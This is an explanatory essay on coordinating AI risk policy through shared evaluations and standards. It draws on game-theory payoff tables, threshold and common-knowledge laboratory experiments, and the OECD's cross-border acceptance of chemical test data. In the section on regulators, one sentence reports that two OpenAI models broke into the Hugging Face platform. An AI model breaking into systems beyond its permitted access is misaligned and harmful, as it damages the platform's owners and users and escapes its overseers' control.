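# Institutional coordination on AI risk through shared evaluations and standards

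## What it means to coordinate through shared evaluations and standards

Institutional coordination on AI risk is the effort by separate organisations to make their decisions about dangerous AI systems fit together. Companies build the models, governments and independent laboratories test some of them, regulators enforce rules, and standards bodies write technical norms. An evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or helping a novice handle a pathogen. A standard is an agreed way of doing something. Many of these organisations expect that sharing both will help them act together. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, for instance, describes a future in which national institutions use the same methods and trust each other's evidence. However, institutions that know the same facts may still fail to coordinate their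 actions.

### Who sees what, and who decides

Frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable current models, know the most. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that only they see their user data, commercial figures and the results of their internal attack tests. They also decide what safeguards to put on a model and when to release it. But they cannot see inside rival companies, whose best systems may be in internal use for months before public release.

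Third-party evaluators, which test models they did not build, depend on developers for access and often get little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators could usually put questions to a model but not examine its internal workings, and that they had days rather than weeks to test it. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator chooses its tests and reports its findings, but it cannot stop a release, and the company it is judging may be paying for its services.

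AISI is an AI institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department and until recently called CAISI. Such institutes have technical staff and official standing, but they have depended largely on developers' consent for access. They also depend on their own governments. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

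Regulators can compel companies to act, but they mostly rely on public scores, company reports and news of accidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to gather its own evidence by demanding technical documents and evaluating models. It can also order corrections and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) sets out these powers article by article. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit is small, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the headcount. When two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the EU learned of it from a company blog post, as Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained.

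Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) bring together national delegations, which work by consensus and typically revise a standard every five years. These bodies have no special insight into any model. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that compliance is voluntary unless a law refers to the standard, and criticizes the process as slow.

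### Results, words and procedures

These organisations can share three kinds of thing. *Shared results* are test findings that institutions other than the tester receive and can use. AISI and its US counterpart tested OpenAI's models and its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI says this work led to "concrete improvements in our systems" but does not describe them.

A *common vocabulary* is a set of agreed names, categories or scales that lets separate institutions describe the same thing in the same way. AI testing needs one even for basic terms. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the EU. According to a footnote in its list of definitions, many others use "benchmark" for what the guide calls an "evaluation", and keep "evaluation"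 for the whole testing exercise.

A *standard procedure* is an agreed sequence of steps for testing, reporting or responding. The same guide has one for capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do in a test. The tester sets aside two to five test items for first experiments and uses roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the items to tune the prompts and settings. The tester keeps the remaining 20 to 30 per cent untouched for the final score, because tuning and scoring on the same items would inflate the score.

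Institutions that share evaluations and standards agree on how to measure a model, but they may still disagree about what a result means and how to respond to it. Suppose two institutes run the same test and both find that a model solves 40 of 100 laboratory problems. One thinks a real attacker would still fail on the remaining 60, while the other thinks the 40 solved problems are the hard ones. Even if the institutes agree on what the result means, one government may want to delay the release while the other may accept a filter on biology questions.

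Much current work stops at one of these points. NAAIMES put the interpretation of results outside the scope of its guide. Independent experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026 to pool the scientific evidence. The report interprets that evidence but proposes no specific policies, as CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes.

### Coordination problems and free-rider problems

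Whether shared information is enough depends on why the institutions were acting separately. In a *coordination problem*, each party would do its part if it expected the others to do theirs. For example, suppose two developers, A and B, can each test a new model fully or rush it out. The payoffs in the table are invented, and each cell lists A's first and B's second.

| | B tests fully | B rushes |
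|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by testing if B tests (4 against 3) and by rushing if B rushes (2 against 0). Both companies testing and both companies rushing are therefore stable outcomes, even though neither company wants the second. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

A's choice depends on the probability, *p*, it assigns to B testing. Testing is worth 4*p* to A, and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so A tests when *p* is above two thirds. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this decision rule to AI companies. At *p* = 0.5, A rushes because rushing is worth 2.5 and testing is worth 2. At *p* = 0.9, A tests because testing is worth 3.6 and rushing is worth 2.9. Only A's belief has changed, so credible news that B will test can solve the problem without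 payments or punishments.

The news must reach both sides openly. B is making the same calculation about A, so A must expect B to trust A, and so on. This requires *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Neither a private briefing to each company nor a procedure that outsiders cannot read would create it. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

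A *free-rider problem* is harder to solve because each party gains by leaving the effort to others, whatever the others do. Suppose companies A and B can each pay 3 towards a joint programme of safety tests, and every contribution is worth 2 to each company.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does not | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A and B both do better if both contribute (top left) than if neither does (bottom right). But A gets 1 more by keeping its money whether B contributes (2 instead of 1) or not (0 instead of −1), so knowing what B will do would not change A's choice. With two players this is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and economists call the version for larger groups a public-goods game. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists free-riding on other people's safety investment among the main obstacles to AI safety measures that everyone would welcome.

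Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine for not contributing. A fine of 2 lowers A's bottom row from 2 and 0 to 0 and −2, which makes contributing better by 1 in either case. A reward of 2 for contributing has the same effect, and any fine or reward above 1 is enough. The EU's rules include fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Fines still require information about what each company did.

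Whether AI presents a Prisoner's Dilemma or a stag hunt is disputed, and probably varies with the task. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) treats races for capability as Prisoner's Dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The classification is important because, as Askell and colleagues observe, every change that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but not the other way round.

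### Four ways a shared evaluation could change behaviour

Shared evaluations can reduce the work of checking. If five regulators accept the same sound test, they avoid four repetitions. In the second table, suppose common procedures reduce what a company gives up by contributing from 3 to 1.5. Each company then does better by 0.5 if it contributes, whatever the other does, so the free-rider problem disappears without a fine. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) reaches a compatible result with an evolutionary model of AI ethics guidelines, in which cooperation is more likely in small groups where it requires little sacrifice and failure looks dangerous. But an error in a shared test affects everyone who relies on it. This is a reason for evaluators to share enough detail for others to judge a test's limits and, where feasible, repeat it, as Innovation, Science and Economic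 Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends.

A shared evaluation can also bring parties' beliefs about danger closer together, and so change the incentives they think they face. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe attached to racing. When the states are close rivals and expect little harm from losing control of the technology, racing is the only stable outcome. If they expect more harm, the game becomes a coordination problem in which a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. If they expect greater harm still, each state pauses in its own interest.

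Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found much the same pattern for two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. At low risk, only racing is an equilibrium. At medium risk, both racing and holding to a safe pace are, and at high risk, racing no longer is. Neither model is evidence about how real governments or firms behave, but both suggest that a test result would matter most near a boundary between regions. A reassuring result there, right or wrong, could also do harm by turning a pause back into a race.

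A shared evaluation can also show each company what the other is doing. Suppose the two companies in the free-rider table face their choice repeatedly, value each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, and stop contributing for good once they see the other hold back. Visibility helps here only because each company is ready to retaliate. Contributing forever is worth 1/(1 − *d*). Holding back brings 2 once and nothing afterwards, so a company gains nothing by it if *d* is at least one half. If the other company takes two rounds to notice, holding back brings 2 + 2*d* and *d* must be at least 0.71, so delay weakens the threat of retaliation. Fudenberg and Koh find the same effect when firms can hide their internal capabilities until release. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes a safe pace harder to sustain.

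Finally, an evaluation result can trigger a response that the parties agreed on in advance. Frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safeguards to what their models can do. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which further safeguards are required. Setting such a rule lets the parties decide how to act before there is a model to release and money at stake. It also lets others know what to expect, which raises *p* in the coordination problem. The weak point is measurement. A developer that makes little effort at elicitation may never find that its model has crossed a threshold, and the thresholds themselves are often vague. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, welcomed such "if-then" commitments in a statement carried by the news agency AAP in February 2026, but said that risk management still had "limited quantitative benchmarks".

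### Five questions for any case

Claims that a shared test or standard improved safety are common, in AI and in older industries. Five questions help to judge them.

1. What did the institutions share: results, a vocabulary, a procedure, or some mixture?
2. Who checked it, and did the checker depend on the party under test?
3. What action followed, and by whom? A meeting or a published report does not count as a change in conduct.
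4. How strong is the evidence that sharing had an effect?
5. What else could explain the outcome?

The last two questions are hard to answer because nearly all the evidence is observational. Countries and companies choose whether to join a common standard, and those that join may already have been more careful. Standards also tend to arrive after an accident, together with new laws, press attention and frightened customers, any of which could have produced the improvement. The disasters that matter most are rare, so a decade without one is little evidence that a standard works. Dave and colleagues point out that the interesting questions in AI evaluation generally are counterfactual, about what would have happened under a different arrangement, and that experimental data are often missing.

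Researchers have built a simulation with six model developers, a regulator, funders and 51 groups of customers, in which they can change one rule and hold the rest fixed. They present it as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. Laboratory experiments on thresholds allow random assignment, but they study volunteers rather than institutions. For real institutions, the most persuasive evidence is usually a documented decision that changed after the institution received a finding, ideally compared with a similar institution that did not receive the finding and did not change course.

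## Laboratory experiments on thresholds and common knowledge

In laboratory experiments, researchers put volunteers into small groups, vary what the members know and pay them according to their choices. Some experiments vary how precisely a group knows the effort needed to avert a shared loss, and others vary what members know about each other's knowledge. Both kinds are relevant to shared evaluations, because an evaluation can give institutions more information about a danger and make that information public.

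### Known and uncertain thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied why countries agree on a limit for dangerous climate change and then do too little to stay within it. They tested 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten, without mentioning the climate. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a joint fund. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the fund paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the fund fell short of a threshold, every member lost a further sum, €15 in the basic version. Each student also received a separate €20 so that nobody would lose money overall.

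With a threshold of 150 chips, each member finished with €12.50 if all ten bought 15 chips, and lost €4 if nobody bought any. Before buying, each member proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. The proposals and pledges weren't binding, but everyone saw them. The members then chose how many chips to buy, once and all at the same time.

Barrett and Dannenberg assigned ten groups to each of four versions of the experiment. Where the threshold or the loss was uncertain, every value in the range was equally likely, and a computerised wheel picked the value after the students had chosen.

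| Threshold (chips) | Loss per member | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but all 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold suffered the loss. Sixteen of them bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it. The other four reduced its probability to between 80 and 93 per cent and then lost on the spin of the wheel.

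The students who faced an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than those who knew it (about 166 chips against 150) and pledged slightly more. But about four in five of them then bought less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of those who knew the threshold bought at least as much as they had pledged. The two groups that missed a known threshold each failed because one member bought far less than pledged.

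### Why the width of the range matters

A short calculation explains the collapse. Suppose each of *n* players loses *X* if total contributions miss the threshold, and each unit costs its contributor *c*. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width *R*. Once contributions reach the bottom of that range, each further unit lowers the probability of the loss by 1/*R*, which saves the contributor *X*/*R* and the group *nX*/*R* on average.

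A player who cares only about their own average payoff will buy another unit if *X*/*R* is greater than *c*, that is, if *R* is smaller than *X*/*c*. The group benefits from another unit as long as *R* is smaller than *nX*/*c*. When *R* lies between these two values, the players face a free-rider problem, because every extra unit is good for the group but bad for the person who buys it.

Suppose ten players each stand to lose €15, and a unit of contribution costs €1. If *R* is 100, one more unit is worth €0.15 to its contributor and €1.50 to the group, so buying it benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. If better science narrows *R* to 10, while the size of the loss and the players' generosity stay the same, the unit is worth €1.50 to its contributor, who gains €0.50 by paying for it.

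In this example the dividing line is at *R* = 15. In the Magdeburg game each chip also returned €0.05 to its buyer, which cut the net cost of an expensive chip to €0.95 and moved the line to 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with three further ranges, two of them close to the line. The comparison covers 500 students and reuses the 2012 experiment's results for the known threshold and the widest range.

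| Threshold (chips) | *R* | Average return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips bought per group | Members who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | – | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

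Groups' chances of avoiding the loss fell sharply between range widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicts. At a width of 10, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of doing so. At a width of 20, no group contributed enough to reach even the bottom of the range. Reducing the width from 100 to 20 therefore raised contributions by half but did not help any group avoid the loss. The extra contributions made no difference because the loss was all or nothing, but they would have reduced the harm if it shrank gradually as precautions increased.

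Narrowing the range of possible thresholds enough turns the free-rider problem into a coordination problem, but contributing nothing remains an equilibrium. If nobody else buys chips and the threshold is at least 145, a player who buys the maximum of 20 still leaves the fund at least 125 short. That player would pay €0.10 for each cheap chip and get €0.05 back. Players must therefore come to expect contributions from each other, and proposals and pledges helped them do so only when keeping a pledge was in their own interest.

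Other experiments support the main result. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group that knew the threshold succeeded, and uncertainty generally reduced success. Success fell most when players also didn't know the probabilities of the different thresholds. AI is closer to this condition than to one with known probabilities, because there is no agreed probability distribution for how much precaution is enough.

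In the Magdeburg games, a group faced the same uncertainty throughout. Evaluation results tend to arrive later, when companies and governments already have habits and plans. Hurlstone, White and Newell studied a situation closer to this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six contributed over ten rounds, knowing at first only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the more precise warning increased cooperation and made the loss less likely, though not reliably.

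A vague threshold may still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold.

### Private, shared and common knowledge

The threshold experiments gave every group member the same instructions. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) instead varied what each player knew. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. The players worked in pairs as a butcher and a baker. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. This is a stag hunt, like the first of the two payoff tables for AI companies.

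Some players learned privately that the price of hot dogs was high enough for cooperation to pay, but did not know what their partner knew. Others had shared knowledge, meaning they knew that their partner also knew the price, but the chain of "I know that you know" ended at some point. For the rest, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone, making it common knowledge. In Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas gave cooperation rates of about 15 per cent with private knowledge, 50 per cent with shared knowledge and 85 per cent with common knowledge. Pinker, a co-author, presented slightly different figures in 2016, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports as about 10 per cent, just under half and about 90 per cent.

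Every condition used the same fact and varied only how publicly it was shared. An AI institute that briefs five developers separately gives them private knowledge, or shared knowledge if it tells each one about the other briefings. Publishing the finding is closer to using the loudspeaker. However, the loudspeaker message was that cooperation would be profitable. Publishing a finding that one developer is far ahead of its rivals, or has cut its testing, could just as easily lead everyone to expect a race.

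*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) argues that people reason about what others know only to a limited depth, which makes coordination fragile when nothing is public. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) found that people use public events as a shortcut for inferring common knowledge. In one study, participants watched videos in which two security guards saw a coffee spill, either in full view of each other or from separate hiding places. When the guards could see each other, 89.5 per cent of participants agreed with attributing 18 layers of knowledge about knowledge to them. When the guards were hidden, 17.5 per cent still agreed, wrongly. Some people who receive a confidential finding may likewise assume that everyone knows it. But the study measured judgements about other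 people and involved no decision with money at stake.

The effect of common knowledge is much smaller in larger groups where some members can free-ride. *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) reports three online experiments with a total of 5,580 people. Each player belonged to a group of six and could keep $0.30 or put all of it into a common pot. If enough members contributed (two, four or all six, depending on the version), the experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally among the six. If too few did, the contributors lost their money. Some players knew that everyone had read the same instructions (common knowledge), while others could not be sure that anyone else knew how many contributors the group needed (private knowledge).

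In Deutchman's three experiments, 76, 80 and 83 per cent of players contributed with common knowledge, compared with 69, 74 and 78 per cent with private knowledge. These gaps of five to seven percentage points are much smaller than the roughly seventy points that Thomas reported, partly because most of Deutchman's players contributed even without common knowledge, which left less room for an increase. The players' forecasts of how many others would contribute statistically accounted for the effect. This fits the idea that publicity works through expectations, though the experimenters did not assign those forecasts at random.

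Small differences in how often individuals contribute can still matter for group success when every member is needed. In the first experiment's all-six version, 78 per cent contributed with common knowledge and 65 per cent without it. If members choose independently, common knowledge almost triples the share of groups that succeed, from about 8 per cent to 23 per cent, but more than three quarters still fail. A contributor expects to gain only if the chance that all five others contribute is above one half. At a contribution rate of 78 per cent, that chance is 29 per cent.

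### Mengesha's application to frontier AI

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, uses the climate threshold experiments to explain why AI developers and governments may take too few joint precautions. Mengesha says cooperation collapses when the "location or consequences" of a catastrophic threshold are uncertain, which is right about location but wrong about consequences. Barrett and Dannenberg tested the two kinds of uncertainty separately, and all ten groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss succeeded.

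Their result also has limits. In the calculation above, only the average loss affects the decision, and it was €15 in every version. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was large enough to deter free-riding, because a student who bought nothing while the other nine bought 15 chips each would have saved €5.25 and then lost at least €10.

AI institutions disagree about the average, with some expecting a catastrophe if precautions fail and others a manageable accident. An institution that puts *X* low enough will see no reason to contribute, much as the states in Roussel and colleagues' model race when they expect little harm from losing control. Uncertainty about consequences can therefore undermine cooperation on AI through this disagreement, which the Magdeburg experiment did not create.

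Mengesha also attributes the collapse to uncertainty about how others will respond. This describes a coordination problem and fits the groups whose threshold lay between 145 and 155. When the range ran from 100 to 200, a student lost money by buying the expensive chips, even if certain of what the others would do. If all ten planned to buy 20 chips each and reach complete safety, one student who held back the ten expensive chips would save €9.50 and raise the probability of the loss by ten percentage points, at an average cost of €1.50. Students in that version had also seen each other's pledges, and most broke their own. The registry of planned responses that Mengesha proposes could align expectations, but when uncertainty about the threshold is wide, its success would depend on the penalties attached to it.

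### From students to institutions

A student in Magdeburg stood to lose €15 that the experimenters had supplied. Governments and companies have far more at stake, which affects whether they meet the condition that *R* be smaller than *X*/*c*. A state that fears an enormous loss and faces modest costs could find precautions worthwhile even if nobody knows how much is enough. But a company cannot lose more than its own value, however much everyone else loses, and it may lose a market by delaying a release. The same uncertainty could therefore leave governments with a coordination problem and companies with a free-rider problem.

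The students in each group also had the same money, prices and losses, whereas a few frontier developers control most of the precautions that matter. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues (2011) with unequal players. For three rounds, software made three members of each group contribute the maximum and the other three contribute nothing, which left the non-contributors richer. When the players then made their own choices, the rich still gave much less than the poor. Groups that could exchange pledges avoided the loss far more often, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference, but everyone in that game knew the threshold.

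Contributions also combine differently. In Magdeburg, one student's extra chips could make up for another's missing ones, whereas careful testing by four developers does not make up for a fifth releasing a dangerous model. Deutchman's version in which all six had to contribute is the better comparison for that kind of risk, and it is also the one where a single doubtful member is enough to make contributing a bad bet.

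AI dangers may have no single threshold. Misuse of a model for fraud or hacking can grow gradually as models improve, while help with biological weapons might become dangerous at a particular level of skill, though that level would shift as defences improved. Mengesha acknowledges that AI harms have fuzzy boundaries and that many thresholds are arbitrary. The threshold in these experiments is also the amount of joint effort that averts a loss, whereas a capability threshold is a level of model ability. A test may show precisely that a model has crossed a capability threshold without showing how much security, monitoring or delay would be enough, so it may not reduce *R* in the calculation.

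Institutions have some advantages over the Magdeburg students. *One-shot exogenous interventions increase subsequent coordination in Denmark, Spain and Ghana* cites a review that found that people coordinate better when they can communicate, play repeatedly, belong to small groups and see what others do. Frontier developers are few and meet the same rivals and regulators year after year. They can also negotiate in detail, whereas the students could exchange only two numbers.

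There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, countries recognised a limit of 2°C of warming and then made voluntary pledges that virtually guaranteed they would exceed it. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the students in their experiment behaved the same way when the threshold was uncertain. But the costs of cutting emissions, domestic politics and disputes between rich and poor countries could have produced the same pattern, and no comparable negotiation had a known threshold.

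Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that science can remove enough of the uncertainty about the climate, and recommend using treaties to change the payoffs. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. A country that loses more from such restrictions than it gains by free-riding will want to join, as long as it expects others to join. MARPOL, the treaty against pollution from ships, reduced oil releases from tankers through a technical standard that became more valuable to each country as more countries adopted it. A shared AI test would also become more valuable with wider adoption if, for example, each additional government that accepted its results saved developers another round of testing.

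## Chemical safety tests accepted across borders

Before a company can sell a new pesticide, it usually has to give the government test results on how the product affects people, animals and the environment. A company that sells in several countries could have to repeat the same tests for each one. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, have avoided much of this repetition through a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). MAD is a form of *mutual recognition*, in which one country accepts test results or certificates issued under another's supervision. It covers safety tests on industrial chemicals, pesticides, medicines and similar products, but not trials on human patients.

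Under Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), governments are expected to rely on laboratories they have never visited. In the 1970s, American regulators learned that this was unsafe even with laboratories in their own country.

### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was then the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. According to Rosner and Markowitz, in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*, it carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies for scores of corporations, or 35 to 40 per cent of all tests done in the country's private laboratories. Some of its data were false, and many pesticides that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered based on IBT's results had to go through lengthy retesting. In October 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and making false statements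 to the government.

Regulators could not easily tell from a finished report whether a laboratory had made up its numbers, so they needed access to the laboratory and its original records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected laboratories in the 1970s, found that some safety studies fell short of acceptable practice, and issued regulations on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in December 1978. The EPA proposed its own version after learning of the allegations against IBT. A US-led international expert group based the OECD's GLP principles on the FDA's text.

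GLP is a set of rules for how a laboratory plans, performs, records, archives and reports its studies. The rules make fraud harder to commit and easier to trace, but they have not ended it. ENSSER, a European network of scientists, and allied campaign groups point to a second American scandal, at Craven Laboratories in the 1990s, more than a decade after the FDA issued its rules.

### Common tests and inspected laboratories

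The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires each member country to accept test data from the others if the laboratory followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) and the OECD Test Guidelines, which now include more than 160 agreed methods for measuring such things as skin irritation, effects on fish, or how fast a substance breaks down in soil. The requirement is legally binding, but it applies only to "purposes of assessment" and related protective uses. A country must take the data into account but can interpret them as it likes.

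In 1981 the members had not yet agreed on how to check that foreign laboratories followed GLP. The OECD's *Décision-Recommandation du Conseil sur le respect des principes de bonnes pratiques* (1989) requires countries that do such testing to set up national inspection programmes, recognise each other's assurances, and answer justified questions about a particular laboratory or study. According to a Government of Canada document, the 1989 act meant that members no longer had to accept data from countries without a monitoring authority. A country that neglects inspection therefore risks having foreign regulators reject its laboratories' data.

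Other countries also check the inspectors, through an on-site evaluation of every national programme that the OECD organises once every ten years. With such a long gap, a programme could decline unnoticed between visits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the OECD postponed all the visits planned for 2020 and 2021 to 2022 or later.

Countries outside the OECD have been able to join the system since 1997. A newcomer starts as a provisional adherent, which must accept data from approved countries even though they need not accept its data. According to JD Supra's *China in Talks to Join the OECD System*, it becomes a full adherent once experts from three OECD governments have evaluated and approved its inspection programme on site and the OECD Council has invited it to join. The OECD lists seven full adherents: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. With the OECD's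 38 members, the system covers 45 countries.

### One study, from Ireland to Canada

Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide in Canada and hires an Irish laboratory to feed it to rats for several months. A study director signs a plan that follows the relevant Test Guideline. Staff record every observation and any departure from the plan, and keep the original records. A quality assurance team that takes no part in the study checks that the work complies with GLP. The director approves the final report, and the laboratory attaches a statement that it followed the rules.

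The Irish National Accreditation Board (INAB), the responsible authority according to its *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Compliance Monitoring Programme*, inspects the laboratory from time to time. Under the 1989 act, inspectors interview staff, read the laboratory's procedures and audit selected studies by comparing the raw data with the report. Inspectors must have no financial interest in the laboratory, the study or its sponsor. Their unedited reports go only to regulators, the laboratory and the sponsor, so the public has to trust the system without seeing most of the evidence behind it.

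The company then sends the study to the Canadian regulator, which checks its GLP status, a step covered by the OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019). If the laboratory followed the Test Guideline and GLP, and Ireland's inspection programme has passed its OECD evaluation, Canada must accept the study. If something looks wrong, Canada can ask the Irish authority to inspect the laboratory or audit the study. Before 1989, a government with such concerns had to send its own inspectors abroad, according to the OECD's *Non-quantifiable benefits of the Environment, Health and Safety Programme*.

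Canada still decides how to act on the result. Suppose the rats showed no harm at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. One regulator might divide that dose by 100 to set a limit for people, while another divides it by 300 because children will be exposed. A third might refuse the pesticide because a safer one is already on sale. Each country also decides which kinds of test a company must submit, so a regulator can ask for a study of another effect.

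Governments can share their reviews too, but this saves only part of the work. Reviewing the full file on a new pesticide takes a government an average of 1.95 person-years. Starting from another country's review in the OECD's standard format cuts that by 52 per cent, to just under one person-year.

### How much money the system saves

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that its chemical safety programme, of which Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) is the main part, saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year after costs. The OECD still uses this figure in 2026. Most of the savings come from a small number of very expensive products.

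| Source of saving or cost | € million a year |
|---|---|
| No repeat tests of new pesticides | 206.9 |
| No repeat tests of new biocides (disinfectants, preservatives and the like) | 61.3 |
| Fewer tests of new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
| Shared formats for pesticide files and reviews | 4.2 |
| Fewer tests of existing industrial chemicals | 0.8 |
| Cost of meetings, travel and staff | −8.4 |
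| **Net saving** | **309.5** |

The method, set out in the OECD's *Quantifying the costs and savings*, is simple. Let *N* be the number of new products a year, *C* the cost of testing one of them, *m* the number of regional markets it enters, and *r* the share of tests that each further market would make the company repeat if MAD did not exist. The saving is

*N* × *C* × *r* × (*m* − 1).

For pesticides, at eleven products a year, the savings are 11 × €21.5 million × 0.35 × 2.5, or €206.9 million, about two thirds of the total.

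Nobody can observe *r*, because MAD exists. The OECD's *Responses from the survey of governments and industry* shows that the values of 35 per cent for pesticides and biocides and 30 per cent for industrial chemicals are averages of what companies told the OECD in 2018. The companies benefit from the system, so their estimates may be too high. If the true share for pesticides were 20 per cent, the saving on them would fall to €118 million. The OECD thinks its values are conservative, because a regulator would be unlikely to accept 65 or 70 per cent of data produced by unfamiliar methods. It also left out medicines, where the savings could be large, because the drug companies' answers were inconsistent.

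Two other assumptions raise the estimate. The OECD assumes that every new product is sold in all the regions counted, and that without MAD each region would have developed its own slightly different methods. But governments might have made smaller agreements, and a company could have designed one study to satisfy the strictest regulator it expected to face.

The growth in savings is also less impressive than it looks. The OECD reports that net savings have grown by 75 per cent since its 2010 estimate of €177 million, but that estimate omitted biocides. With biocides excluded from both estimates, the growth is about 40 per cent. Some of that comes from counting 3.5 pesticide markets instead of three, and some from higher testing costs, which increase the savings from each test that isn't repeated.

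### Whether chemicals became safer

The OECD considers faster and better protection of health and the environment the most important benefit of the programme, but the estimate contains no figures on illness, pollution or dangerous products kept off the market. The closest thing to a measured non-financial benefit is a calculation that the programme spares 32,702 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals. This calculation relies on the same assumption about repeat tests.

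MAD could plausibly improve safety in two ways. The 1981 decision mentions a shortage of test facilities and specialists, and a laboratory that does not have to repeat an old study can test another substance. Regulators also receive data from inspected laboratories, an improvement on the conditions that allowed the IBT fraud. However, the United States adopted GLP before MAD existed, so any benefit from inspected laboratories may come from national law rather than the international agreement.

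MAD could also make safety worse, because a single flawed study can reach regulators in 45 countries without a second laboratory repeating it. Inspections are meant to make up for this, but inspectors check whether the laboratory did what it reported doing, so a well-documented study that looks for the wrong effect will pass.

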